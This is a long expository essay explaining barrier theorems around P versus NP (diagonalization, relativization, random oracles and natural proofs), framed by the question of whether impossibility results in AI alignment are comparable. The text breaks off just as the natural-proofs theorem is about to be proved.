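# Barrier theorems in complexity theory, and whether impossibility results in AI alignment play the same role

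## P versus NP, and what it means to prove that a technique cannot work

A barrier theorem is a proof that no argument of a certain kind can settle a certain question. The best-known examples concern P versus NP, the central open question in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires. Since 1975 complexity theorists have found three large families of proof technique that cannot answer the question. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to pursue the aims their designers or users intend, have also proved negative theorems, about what nobody can verify, learn or guarantee. Some people read these theorems as signs that alignment is about as hard as P versus NP. Others suspect that the theorems only rule out badly defined goals.

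### Finding an answer and checking one

Take the formula

(x OR y OR z) AND (NOT x OR NOT y OR z) AND (NOT x OR y OR NOT z),

where each letter stands for true or false. Does some setting of the letters make the whole formula true? Three letters have eight possible settings, and each bracket rules out exactly one of them (the first bracket, for instance, fails only when all three letters are false). Five settings survive, among them x true, y false, z false. If someone wrote out all eight possible brackets of this kind, nothing would survive. Satisfiability, or SAT for short, is the general problem: given any formula built this way, decide whether some setting makes it true.

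Port, in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, compares SAT to drawing up a party list on which one uncle will not come if another does, and a third guest comes only with a fourth. Every extra guest doubles the number of possible lists. In the same way, a formula with ten variables has 1,024 true/false settings, which a computer can try almost instantly. A formula with a hundred variables has about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a machine testing a billion settings a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking a single proposed setting of a hundred variables is still easy, because it only requires substituting the values and reading through the formula once.

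The classes P and NP make this contrast exact. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a successful setting is such a proof. A "no" for SAT has no obvious short proof, but NP does not require one. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve the problem can ignore the proof. The open question is whether the two classes are the same.

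In *P ?= NP*, a survey of the problem, Aaronson (2017) defends using polynomial time as the line between fast and slow algorithms. He concedes that an algorithm taking 1.0000001ⁿ steps would beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps at any practical input size, but such algorithms rarely turn up. Polynomials are also the smallest class of functions that contains the linear ones and is closed under addition, multiplication and composition, so chaining a few efficient procedures together gives an efficient procedure, whichever type of computer runs them.

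SAT is one of tens of thousands of problems that all reduce to one another. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all of them, and P would equal NP.

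A larger class, PSPACE, matters later. It contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. SAT is in PSPACE because a machine can try the settings one after another, reusing the same memory each time. PSPACE also contains problems that seem harder than SAT. In one, two players take turns setting the letters of a formula to true or false, the first trying to make the formula true and the second trying to make it false. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win. Unlike in SAT, a "yes" has no obvious short proof, because a winning strategy needs a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent could make.

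P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. The month before, a paper that Anthropic credits to one of its Claude models had claimed a proof of the algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the paper as leaving P versus NP unresolved. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine". John Nash was similarly pessimistic before the question had a name. Aaronson opens with a letter that Nash sent to the US National Security Agency in 1955, conjecturing that the work needed to break most sufficiently complex ciphers grows exponentially with the length of the key. Nash could not prove it and added, "Nor do I expect it to be proven."

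### Why a lower bound has to cover every algorithm

One efficient algorithm is enough to prove that a problem is easy. P ≠ NP is instead a lower bound, a statement that a problem needs at least a certain amount of some resource. To prove it, someone must show that every polynomial-time algorithm gets SAT wrong on some formula, including algorithms nobody will ever think of. In Fortnow's neural network example, a proof would have to show that every possible set of weights fails at the friendship problem, and then rule out all the other efficient algorithms too.

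Attempted proofs that P ≠ NP usually fail by assuming something about how a sensible algorithm would solve the problem. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) wrote that a published article that claimed to prove P ≠ NP rests on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

The exponential time hypothesis, an unproved lower bound on which hundreds of papers rest, was challenged in October 2026. It is the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which no bracket holds more than three letters, must in the worst case take time that grows exponentially with the number of letters. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on the same Monday that an AI model had disproved it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's paper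 describes an algorithm that counts the successful settings of such formulas in subexponential time. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof assistant Lean, which checks each step of a formalized proof, had accepted a version with a slightly weaker time bound that would still disprove the hypothesis. No independent specialist had validated the work when OpenAI announced it. Two of the people who formulated the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, were organizing a review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis.

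Even if the result stands, P versus NP remains open, because subexponential time can still be far more than polynomial time, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* also notes. But decades without a faster algorithm were apparently poor evidence that none existed, which helps explain why complexity theorists want proofs.

### Diagonalization

Some proofs do cover all programs at once. The oldest method is diagonalization, which constructs a problem that every program on a list gets wrong on at least one input. The standard example is the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given more time. *Some Ways of Thinking Algorithmically About Impossibility* (Williams, 2017) cites a 1965 version by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who showed that, on inputs of length n, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps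 but not in a number of steps proportional to n.

1. Every program is a finite text, so one can list all programs, and one can hand a program its own text as input.
2. Define a program D. Given an input of length n, D reads the program M written at the start of the input, treats the rest as padding, and simulates M on that same input. D stops after n³ steps of its own. If the simulation has finished by then, D outputs the opposite of M's output. If it has not, D outputs "no".
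3. Suppose some program N gave the same outputs as D on every input, in time proportional to n. Hand D the text of N followed by a very long stretch of padding. Simulating N costs more than running it, but with enough padding the simulation fits inside n³ steps.
4. D then outputs the opposite of N's output on that input. So N does not match D after all, and no program that fast does.

Diagonalization gets its name from a table with programs down the side and inputs along the top, where D reverses the entries on the diagonal. If D is allowed exponential time instead of n³, the same argument produces a problem outside P. This proves a lower bound against every polynomial-time program without assuming anything about how those programs work.

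This argument does not carry over directly to SAT, because D relies on having more time than the programs it contradicts. NP's advantage over P is short proofs to check rather than more time, and nobody has found a way to turn that advantage into the power to simulate and contradict every polynomial-time program. A more general worry is that D runs M without examining how M reaches its output. Williams describes universal simulation, which D depends on, as too abstract to distinguish P from NP. Relativization, the first of the three barriers, makes this objection precise.

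### Circuits

From about 1980 many complexity theorists tried a more concrete approach based on Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a function on inputs of one fixed length. The three-bracket formula above becomes a circuit with three input wires and eleven gates, if each AND and OR gate takes two inputs. That circuit only evaluates one formula. A circuit that decides SAT takes the bits that encode a formula as input, and outputs 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Since each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, deciding SAT for formulas of every length requires an infinite family of circuits, one for each length.

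P/poly is the class of problems that circuit families can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length. It contains all of P, because one can unroll a polynomial-time program into a polynomial-size circuit for each input length. One could therefore prove P ≠ NP by studying finite circuits and showing that SAT lies outside P/poly.

But P/poly is also stronger than P, because the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated. For example, a problem's answer might depend only on the length of the input, in a pattern that no program can compute. Each circuit only has to output one constant bit, so the problem is in P/poly even though no computer can solve it. A lower bound against circuits has to rule out these families of unrelated circuits as well.

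Hard functions are nevertheless common. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions from ten input bits to one output bit. As inputs lengthen, the number of functions grows far faster than the number of small circuits, so most functions need circuits of exponential size. This counting argument proves that hard functions exist, but it doesn't show that any particular function, such as SAT, is one of them. In 2017, Williams called it "amazing" that nobody could yet rule out polynomial-size circuits for all of NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP.

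He does not accept that the sheer number of programs is the obstacle. A proof that a sorting procedure always works covers infinitely many inputs, and nobody finds that mysterious. Programs, like those inputs, are finite objects. The difficulty seems to lie in the particular arguments people have tried, and barrier theorems are about such arguments.

### Barrier theorems and impossibility theorems

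An impossibility theorem proves that no method can achieve a goal as defined. The textbook case is the ancient problem of trisecting an angle, which means constructing an angle exactly a third as large as a given one, using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure does this for every angle. A compass and ruler can produce only those lengths that can be obtained from the starting length by arithmetic and repeated square roots. Trisecting a 60° angle would produce the cosine of 20°, which is a solution of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and no solution of that equation can be obtained this way.

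With two marks on the ruler, you can trisect the angle. You draw a circle around the corner of the angle, with a radius equal to the distance between the marks, and extend one arm backwards through the corner and out of the circle. You then lay the ruler through the point where the other arm meets the circle and slide it, keeping it on that point, until one mark sits on the circle and the other on the extended line. The ruler now meets that line at exactly a third of the original angle. This construction, traditionally credited to Archimedes, was some two thousand years old when Wantzel wrote. His theorem permanently rules out a general method of trisection under the original rules, which don't allow marks on the ruler, but it doesn't rule out methods like this one that break those rules.

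A barrier theorem proves that no argument with a stated property can settle a given question, but it leaves both answers possible. The barrier theorems about P versus NP are not evidence that P = NP, nor do they show that P ≠ NP has no proof. The second claim would be an independence result, a much stronger theorem showing that the accepted axioms of mathematics cannot decide the question. The barrier theorems leave room for arguments that lack the stated property, just as Wantzel's theorem leaves room for constructions with a marked ruler. But using a marked ruler changes the problem, whereas a new kind of argument for P ≠ NP would prove the same statement that the old arguments could not.

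P ≠ NP, if proved, would itself be an impossibility theorem, stating that no polynomial-time algorithm decides SAT. This makes it easy to confuse with the barrier theorems, which limit the ways of proving it. Even once proved, P ≠ NP would leave a gap between the goal as defined and the goal as wanted, as in the marked-ruler example, because it is a worst-case result about the hardest formulas. Fortnow remarks that it could be true while SAT-solving programs and neural networks work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Aaronson grants that this sometimes happens, but points to cryptography, where people choose hard instances on purpose.

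### Olah's scale

The comparison with alignment is common in large part because of a diagram. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, posted it in a 2023 Twitter thread about how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe. It has five labelled marks: "Trivial", "Steam Engine", "Apollo", "P vs. NP" and "Impossible". That July, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) adopted it as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. Researchers still use it to say how hard they think alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thought that the Apollo mark could well be right. He was "somewhat skeptical" of the P vs. NP mark, though he accepted that the truth might be close to it.

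Saying that alignment is as hard as P versus NP compares it with settling that question, not with solving SAT quickly, and the amount of work can't be the measure of difficulty. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), a long post on the forum LessWrong, puts the effort spent on P versus NP so far at 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, and the effort spent on rocketry up to and including Apollo at about three and a half million. These figures are guesses that the post's author obtained from a language model, but they could be off by a factor of ten or more without changing which is larger. The post concludes that beyond Apollo, its scale of difficulty measures how much a problem needs a new way of thinking that money and staff can't provide. It describes the P versus NP level as a little implausible for alignment, because safety work in most fields consists of layering precautions until the result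 is safe enough.

"P vs. NP" and "Impossible" are next to each other on Olah's diagram, but they are different kinds of difficulty. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, and Aaronson thinks it reasonable to conjecture that this is also provable. If alignment belongs at "P vs. NP", it has a solution that present methods cannot reach, and a barrier theorem about those methods would be evidence for this. If it belongs at "Impossible", it has no solution, and an impossibility theorem would be evidence for this, provided that the goal in the theorem is the one people actually want from an aligned system. Alignment researchers have so far proved theorems on verifying a system's behaviour, learning what humans value and judging debates between AI systems, but these are not labelled as barrier theorems or impossibility theorems.

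## Relativization: proofs that ignore how a computation works

In the time hierarchy argument, the program D reverses the output of another program M regardless of how M computed it. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found a way to test whether arguments of this kind could settle P versus NP. They gave every machine access to the same oracle, an imagined subroutine that determines in one step whether an item belongs to a fixed set. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others.

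### Machines with an oracle

Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, describe a machine with an extra tape for questions. The machine writes a string on the tape and enters a special state. One step later it is in a "yes" state if the string belongs to the set and in a "no" state if it doesn't. Writing the question takes time in the usual way, but the answer costs a single step, however hard the set is to compute. (Some alignment theorists let an oracle stand for human judgement, but here it is only a set of strings.)

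Pᴬ is the class of problems that polynomial-time machines can solve with an oracle for the set A. NPᴬ is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that such machines can check. If A is SAT, then Pᴬ contains SAT, because the machine can query the oracle. If A is empty, the oracle's answer is always "no", so Pᴬ is P.

Nobody hopes to build an oracle. Theorists use them to find out what a proof depends on. A relativizing proof is one that stays valid when every machine in it has the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. The time hierarchy argument passes this test at each of its four steps:

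1. A program with an oracle is still a finite text, with one extra instruction for asking a question. The contents of the oracle are not part of the text. One can therefore still list all the programs and hand each of them its own text as input.
2. D still simulates M one step at a time. When M asks about a string, D asks its own oracle about the same string and uses the answer to continue the simulation.
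3. A question costs D about as much as it costs M, so the oracle does not make the simulation disproportionately slow. With enough padding it still fits inside n³ steps.
4. D outputs the opposite of N's output, where N is the fast program that supposedly matched D. This contradiction never depended on how N computed anything, so an oracle cannot remove it.

All the machines must share the same oracle, because step 2 would fail if M had one and D did not. The theorem therefore holds relative to every oracle, and so does its corollary that exponential time solves problems that polynomial time cannot. In the lecture slides *Computational Complexity*, de Haan traces diagonalization proofs to two properties of machines: strings can represent them, and one machine can simulate another efficiently. Both properties still hold when the machines are given any oracle, so a proof that uses nothing else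 about machines relativizes.

### An oracle that makes P and NP equal

Let A be a PSPACE-complete set, meaning that A is in PSPACE and that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any problem in PSPACE into a question about A. One example comes from the game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula.

With A as the oracle, a polynomial-time machine can solve any problem in PSPACE by translating each instance into an instance of A and querying the oracle, so Pᴬ contains PSPACE.

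Every problem in NPᴬ is also in PSPACE. To decide such a problem, a machine with polynomial memory can try every possible short proof, reusing the same memory each time. Whenever the checking procedure would query the oracle, the machine computes the answer itself, which it can do because the query is short and A is in PSPACE. Since PSPACE is contained in Pᴬ, and Pᴬ is always contained in NPᴬ, all three classes are equal, and the oracle is so powerful that short proofs no longer give NP any advantage.

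Baker and colleagues also give a self-referential oracle, A, with the same effect. It consists of triples, each made up of a checking program, an input x and a row of n zeros. A triple belongs to A exactly when some proof makes the program, itself using A as its oracle, accept x in fewer than n steps. This definition works because the triple is at least n symbols long, and a run of fewer than n steps only has time to ask A about shorter strings. A polynomial-time machine can then answer any NPᴬ question by asking A about one triple.

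### An oracle that makes them different

The other oracle, B, has to be built in stages, along with a problem about B: given an input of length n, does B contain any string of length n? This problem is in NPᴮ for any B, because if the answer is "yes", any string of length n in B is a short proof, and checking it takes one question to B. The aim is to choose B so that every polynomial-time machine gets the problem wrong on some input.

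The construction starts with B empty and a list of all polynomial-time machines, each with a clock that stops it when its time runs out. Suppose the first machine runs for at most n³ steps on an input of length n. On a string of ten zeros, it runs for at most 1,000 steps, so it can query B about at most 1,000 strings. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of length 10, so it leaves at least 24 of them unqueried. Because B is still empty, the answer to every query is "no".

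If the machine outputs "yes", we keep all strings of length 10 out of B for good, so the answer is wrong. If it outputs "no", we add to B one of the 24 or more strings it never asked about. The machine would still output "no" with the enlarged B, because it never asks about the added string. But B now contains a string of length 10, so this answer is also wrong.

At length 9 the machine would have 729 steps but only 512 strings would exist, so the count would not guarantee that the machine left any string unqueried. But 2ⁿ eventually overtakes every polynomial, so there is a suitable length for every machine on the list.

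Later stages must not change the results of earlier ones. In its 1,000 steps, the first machine could have asked about strings up to 1,000 symbols long, and it got the answer "no" each time. Adding one of those strings to B later might change what the machine does. Baker and colleagues avoid this by using only lengths above 2¹⁰, or 1,024, at the next stage. Suppose the second machine may take n¹⁰ steps. At length 1,025, it can ask at most about 1.3 × 10³⁰ questions, too few to cover the roughly 3.6 × 10³⁰⁸ strings of that length. The construction continues through the whole list of polynomial-time machines, so each one is wrong about B at least once. Therefore Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ.

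Dewan notes in *On the hardness of proving circuit lower bounds* that this proof about the limits of diagonalization is, ironically, itself a diagonalization. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but the same method doesn't separate P from NP. A machine looking for a string in B can only query one string after another without clues, whereas a machine trying to solve SAT can read the whole formula and simplify it or look for patterns. The P versus NP question is whether such methods can ever solve SAT in polynomial time, and the construction of B avoids it by giving the machine no structure to use.

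### Why no relativizing proof can settle the question

Suppose somebody had a relativizing proof that P ≠ NP. Giving every machine in it the oracle A would turn it into a proof that Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ, which is false. In the same way, the oracle B would turn a relativizing proof that P = NP into a proof that Pᴮ = NPᴮ, which is also false. So any proof of either answer must contain at least one step that fails for some oracle, though the other steps can still relativize.

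Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that ordinary diagonalization could separate P from NP, and they also doubted that there was a general method for turning NP machines into polynomial-time ones. Studying "natural, specific decision problems" seemed more promising to them.

They found the same thing for related questions. One is whether NP equals co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof. With one of their oracles NP equals co-NP while P is still smaller, and with another NP and co-NP differ. A relativizing proof therefore can't settle whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Dewan adds an oracle that Christopher Wilson constructed in 1985, relative to which every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits. So proving the circuit lower bound against NEXP whose absence Williams found amazing also requires a non-relativizing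 argument.

The barrier matters partly because most proofs in complexity theory relativize. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Lance Fortnow looked back over nearly two decades and hundreds of theorems, and wrote that all of them relativized except for some results about interactive proofs. Early on, some people suspected that questions like P versus NP could not be settled from the axioms of set theory. According to Fortnow, most researchers had given up that idea by 1994 for lack of evidence.

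### Differences that come from the oracle

An oracle can make two classes differ for reasons that have little to do with what the classes can compute. The oracle B separates P from NP because a deterministic polynomial-time machine can query only polynomially many strings, while an NP machine, across all the short proofs it might receive, can query all 2ⁿ strings of length n. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues doubt whether such a separation reflects the power of the classes at all, rather than the rules for querying the oracle.

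Ronald Book, Timothy Long and Alan Selman changed those rules. They limited an NP machine to polynomially many questions in total, across all its possible proofs. Then any oracle that separated P from NP would also prove that P ≠ NP for machines with no oracle. Baker and colleagues had already noticed that their own proofs fail if the machine has a tape listing the members of the oracle set in order, instead of a subroutine it can query. Paul Morris pointed out to them that in this version P = NP would imply that Pᴬ = NPᴬ for every oracle A.

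None of this removes the barrier, because the time hierarchy argument and others like it do carry over to ordinary oracles. A single oracle relative to which they would prove something false is enough to show that they can't settle P versus NP. But B should not count as evidence that P and NP really differ.

Fortnow collects cases where the rules for accessing the oracle cause more obvious trouble. The linear speedup theorem is, roughly, that any program can be made faster by any constant factor, such as a hundred, by packing several symbols into each square of the machine's tape. Shlomo Moran found that it fails relative to some oracles. The usual rules don't allow packed symbols in questions to the oracle, so the faster machine doesn't have time to write out the longest questions the slower machine can. If the rules allow packed questions, the theorem holds again.

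Memory limits raise a harder problem, because one has to decide whether the tape for questions counts as memory. If it does, a machine with polynomial memory can't ask an exponentially long question, and some standard theorems fail. If it doesn't, the machine can ask such questions, but other standard theorems fail.

In 1977 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that a machine can solve more problems with a given amount of memory than with the same amount of time. Their proof combines simulation with diagonalization, but Hartmanis and colleagues built an oracle relative to which the theorem is false. They concluded that these two techniques had produced a non-relativizing theorem two years after Baker, Gill and Solovay's paper, though hardly anyone had treated it as a challenge to the barrier. Fortnow argues that most early examples of non-relativizing theorems fail to relativize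 because the machines lack proper access to the oracle. That seems to apply here too, since the simulating machine has too little memory to write the longest oracle queries of the machine it simulates.

Even so, Hartmanis and colleagues used the example to explain that an oracle destroys a property they call coherence. In a coherent computation, each step depends only on the machine's current state and the few symbols under its heads. This lets us describe an entire ordinary computation with a compact formula, or recompute parts of it when needed instead of storing everything. A step that consults an oracle can depend on a long string all at once. A proof that overcomes the relativization barrier for a substantive reason will probably have to use coherence.

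### Random oracles

If specially built oracles are misleading, one remedy is to choose an oracle at random, tossing a coin for each string and including the string if the coin lands heads. Charles Bennett and John Gill studied such oracles in 1981 and showed that Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ with probability 1, that is, for almost all oracles. This and most of their other results agreed with what complexity theorists already believed. Bennett and Gill therefore proposed the random oracle hypothesis, which states that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without an oracle. If it were true, their theorem would imply P ≠ NP.

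The random oracle hypothesis is false. Stuart Kurtz gave a counterexample within a few years, but it looked artificial. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gave a much more natural one using IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier that tosses coins questions an untrusted, all-powerful prover. If the correct answer is "yes", the prover must be able to make the verifier accept with probability above 2/3, and if it is "no", no prover may be able to do so with probability 1/3 or more. Without an oracle, IP = PSPACE, which is the leading example of a theorem that does not relativize, but the paper showed that the two classes are different for almost all oracles.

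Their argument resembles the construction of B, with probabilities added. Consider whether the oracle contains an odd number of strings of length n. A machine with polynomial memory can query all 2ⁿ strings one at a time, keeping track only of whether the count so far is odd or even. A verifier can query only polynomially many, so when n is large, there is some string that, for most oracles, it has at most a 1/3 chance of querying.

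Take an oracle for which the correct answer is "yes", and change whether that one string belongs to it. The count goes from odd to even, so the correct answer becomes "no", but the best prover's chance of success falls by at most 1/3. If it was above 2/3 before, it is still above 1/3, which is too high for a "no". The verifier therefore fails on at least one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues pair up oracles in this way to show that, at each large length, a verifier succeeds on at most two thirds of them. Over infinitely many lengths, its chance of always succeeding shrinks to zero.

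They then loosened the definition slightly, so that the verifier must accept with probability above 1/2 when the answer is "yes" and below 1/2 when it is "no", with no gap required between the two probabilities. The resulting class equals PSPACE relative to every oracle. Without an oracle, both versions equal PSPACE, but relative to almost all oracles only the looser one does. Because such a small change in the definition reverses the result for almost all oracles, that result is a poor guide to whether two classes are equal without an oracle.

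Fortnow argues that nobody should have believed the hypothesis. A random set contains an enormous amount of information, and once the set is fixed, one can design a problem for which one type of machine can exploit that information and another can't. An empty oracle has no information, so there is no reason to expect the two cases to agree. In his view, we learn no more about the real world from a theorem about almost all oracles than from the existence of a single oracle. Bennett and Gill's result therefore rules out relativizing proofs that P = NP, which B had already ruled out.

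### How Fortnow reads oracle results

Fortnow learned this caution partly from his own mistake. He and Michael Sipser built an oracle relative to which some problems in co-NP have no interactive proofs, and they conjectured that the same was true without the oracle. In 1989 he and three coauthors proved the opposite. Their result also undid a common belief of the 1980s. Hopcroft had written in 1984 that nobody had yet solved a problem that different oracles settle in opposite ways, and that people generally took this to mean that the solutions were "beyond the current state of mathematics". The oracles had shown only that relativizing proofs were not enough to solve such problems.

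Fortnow's 1994 paper still defends oracles as a research tool. If a statement fails relative to some oracle, a researcher trying to prove it knows that relativizing methods cannot work. If nobody can find such an oracle, an ordinary proof may be within reach. Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser tried to build an oracle relative to which one hierarchy of interactive proofs was infinite, and their repeated failures led them to a proof that the hierarchy collapses. Oracles also help to identify new techniques. In 1989 Noam Nisan proved a theorem about interactive proofs with several provers that was already known to fail relative to some oracle. Fortnow, Carsten Lund and Howard Karloff analysed his proof and combined its techniques with some new ones to prove a similar theorem for a single prover. Several later papers on interactive proofs extended these techniques. Fortnow does, however, discourage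 proving theorems about oracles for their own sake.

He was more pessimistic in his 2016 blog post *We Still Can't Beat Relativization*. He wrote that complexity theory had found no new non-relativizing technique in 25 years, and that the few later non-relativizing results had only reused the work on interactive proofs from around 1990. For nearly all the open questions about classes between P and PSPACE, researchers had built some oracles that make the answer yes and others that make it no.

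Commenters objected that Ryan Williams had proved a non-relativizing lower bound for NEXP against a restricted type of circuit. One added that every known SAT algorithm that beats exhaustive search is non-relativizing. This makes sense, because such an algorithm has to use the structure of the formula, and an oracle gives it no formula to examine. Dewan also lists Williams's 2011 theorem as getting past relativization. The objection looks right, and Williams's method is hard to see as a mere reuse of interactive proofs. But the theorem concerns a class far larger than NP and circuits much weaker than general ones, so it does little to address Fortnow's main worry.

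A newer hypothesis is an attempt to describe the limits of current methods, including interactive proofs. According to *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026), Hirahara, Lu and Ren proposed in 2023 that anything current techniques can prove holds relative to every oracle that is itself in PSPACE. Even IP = PSPACE passes this weaker test. A machine with polynomial memory can compute such an oracle's answers itself, so the oracle leaves PSPACE unchanged, and IP was already equal to PSPACE. P ≠ NP fails the test because the PSPACE-complete set A is in PSPACE, and P and NP are equal relative to A. If the hypothesis is right, the easier of the two 1975 constructions is therefore enough to show that current techniques, including those that got past relativization, cannot prove P ≠ NP.

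## Natural proofs: lower bounds that would also break cryptography

Arguments about the gates and wires of a circuit need not relativize. In the 1980s, complexity theorists used such arguments to prove that several weak kinds of circuit cannot compute some very simple functions, and they hoped to strengthen these methods enough to handle P/poly. In *Natural Proofs*, which first appeared in the early 1990s, Razborov and Rudich (1999) explained why this was unlikely to work. The known proofs that one particular function is hard also provide an efficient test that recognizes a large share of all hard functions. Such a test for P/poly would break forms of cryptography that most experts believe to be secure. Aaronson says that Michael Sipser and perhaps a few others already knew of this obstacle in the 1980s.

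### Constructivity, largeness and usefulness

The truth table of a Boolean function lists its outputs on all possible inputs. A function of n input bits has a table with N = 2ⁿ entries. When n = 10, the table has 1,024 entries, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. To choose one at random, you toss a coin for each entry.

The usual way to prove that a function has no small circuits is to find a property that it has and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich put three conditions on such a property.

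*Constructivity* means that a program given the function's whole truth table can decide in time polynomial in N whether the function has the property. This is a loose requirement, because a polynomial in N is exponential in n.

*Largeness* means that at least a fraction 1/Nᶜ of all functions have the property, for some constant c. With ten input bits and c = 1, this is one function in 1,024, or 2¹⁰¹⁴ functions.

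*Usefulness* against P/poly means that functions with the property need circuits that eventually outgrow every polynomial in n.

A natural proof is a circuit lower bound that rests on a property meeting all three conditions. (It is enough if the property contains a narrower one that is constructive and large.)

A property can easily meet any two of the three conditions. A property that every function has is constructive and large, but it isn't useful because functions with small circuits have it too. If SAT has no small circuits, the property of being the SAT function is useful. It is also constructive, since a program can compute SAT's truth table and compare. But it isn't large, since only one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions on 10 input bits has it. The property of needing more than n^(log n) gates is useful by definition, and it is large because small circuits are too scarce to compute more than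 a tiny fraction of functions. However, the obvious way to check it is to try every circuit up to that size, and the number of circuits grows faster than any polynomial in N.

Constructivity is the hardest condition to justify. Razborov and Rudich defend it empirically, on the grounds that nearly all properties that come up in combinatorics can be decided this quickly and that the known lower bounds use only such properties. Arora and Barak (2007), in a draft of *Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach*, call it the most controversial of the three conditions, because there is no inherent reason why a mathematical proof should come with an efficient algorithm.

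### Why the parity proof is natural

The parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. In the early 1980s Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute it. These circuits have polynomial size and a number of layers that stays fixed as the input grows, and their AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs.

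They take any small constant-depth circuit and fix most of its input bits at random. An AND gate outputs 0 if any input is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, so gates with many inputs almost always become constant. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a circuit that depends on only a few of the many bits still free, and fixing those few makes its output constant. Parity never becomes constant this way, because as long as one bit is free, flipping it changes the output.

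A function has the property used in this proof if fixing all but k of its input bits never makes it constant. The value of k varies between versions of the proof, and Arora and Barak use nᵋ for a small constant ε. The illustration here uses n = 10 and k = 5.

To check constructivity, we count the cases a program has to examine. There are 252 ways to choose the five free bits and 32 ways to set the other five, which makes 8,064 cases. In each case the program looks up 32 table entries and checks whether they are all equal, so it needs 258,048 lookups in total. In general there are at most 3ⁿ cases, because each bit is 0, 1 or free, and each case needs at most N lookups, so the total is below N³.

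The property satisfies largeness because nearly every function has it. In a random table, 32 given entries are all equal with probability 2/2³², so the chance that this happens in at least one of the 8,064 cases is below four in a million. The exceptions become even rarer as n grows.

The layer-by-layer argument proves usefulness without using anything specific to parity, so it applies to every function with the property. Because almost all functions have the property, the proof that parity is hard for constant-depth circuits also proves that almost all functions are hard for them.

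Other proofs look much more specific. In 1987 Roman Smolensky proved that small constant-depth circuits cannot compute parity even with extra gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by three. He showed that low-degree polynomials over a field with three elements approximate all such circuits well, but not parity. The obvious property here is that no low-degree polynomial approximates the function, but Razborov and Rudich did not know how to check that efficiently. They replaced it with a condition on the rank of a matrix, which a program can compute quickly from the truth table. To prove largeness, they paired each function f with the function that outputs 1 exactly where f and parity differ. At least one function in each pair has the new property, so at least half of all functions have it. According to *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026),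 whenever a proof in the literature looks unnatural, a slight change makes it also work for random functions.

Largeness provably holds for one common strategy, which gives each function a complexity score. A single input bit or its negation scores at most 1, and joining two functions with AND or OR gives at most the sum of their scores. A high score then proves that a function needs a large formula, which is a circuit where each gate's output is used only once. If some function has score c, then at least a quarter of all functions have a score of c/4 or more.

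The proof takes any function g and lets h be the function that outputs 1 exactly where f and g differ. Then

f = (g AND NOT h) OR (h AND NOT g).

If g is random, then g, NOT g, h and NOT h are each equally likely to be any function. Suppose more than three quarters of all functions scored below c/4. Each of these four would then have less than a one-in-four chance of scoring c/4 or more, so for some choice of g all four would score below c/4. The score of f would then be below c, contradicting the assumption that it is at least c. A proof meant to use a deep fact about f alone therefore also shows that at least a quarter of all functions score c/4 or more.

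Razborov and Rudich left out lower bounds for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, because nobody had a workable definition of a random monotone function. They also made no claim about diagonalization, which picks out one function because it can simulate and contradict others, rather than because it resembles a random function.

### The theorem

A pseudorandom function is really a family of functions. A key picks out one of them, each has polynomial-size circuits, and no efficient test can tell the function given by a random key from a truly random one. If sufficiently strong families exist, no natural property is useful against P/poly. The proof is short:

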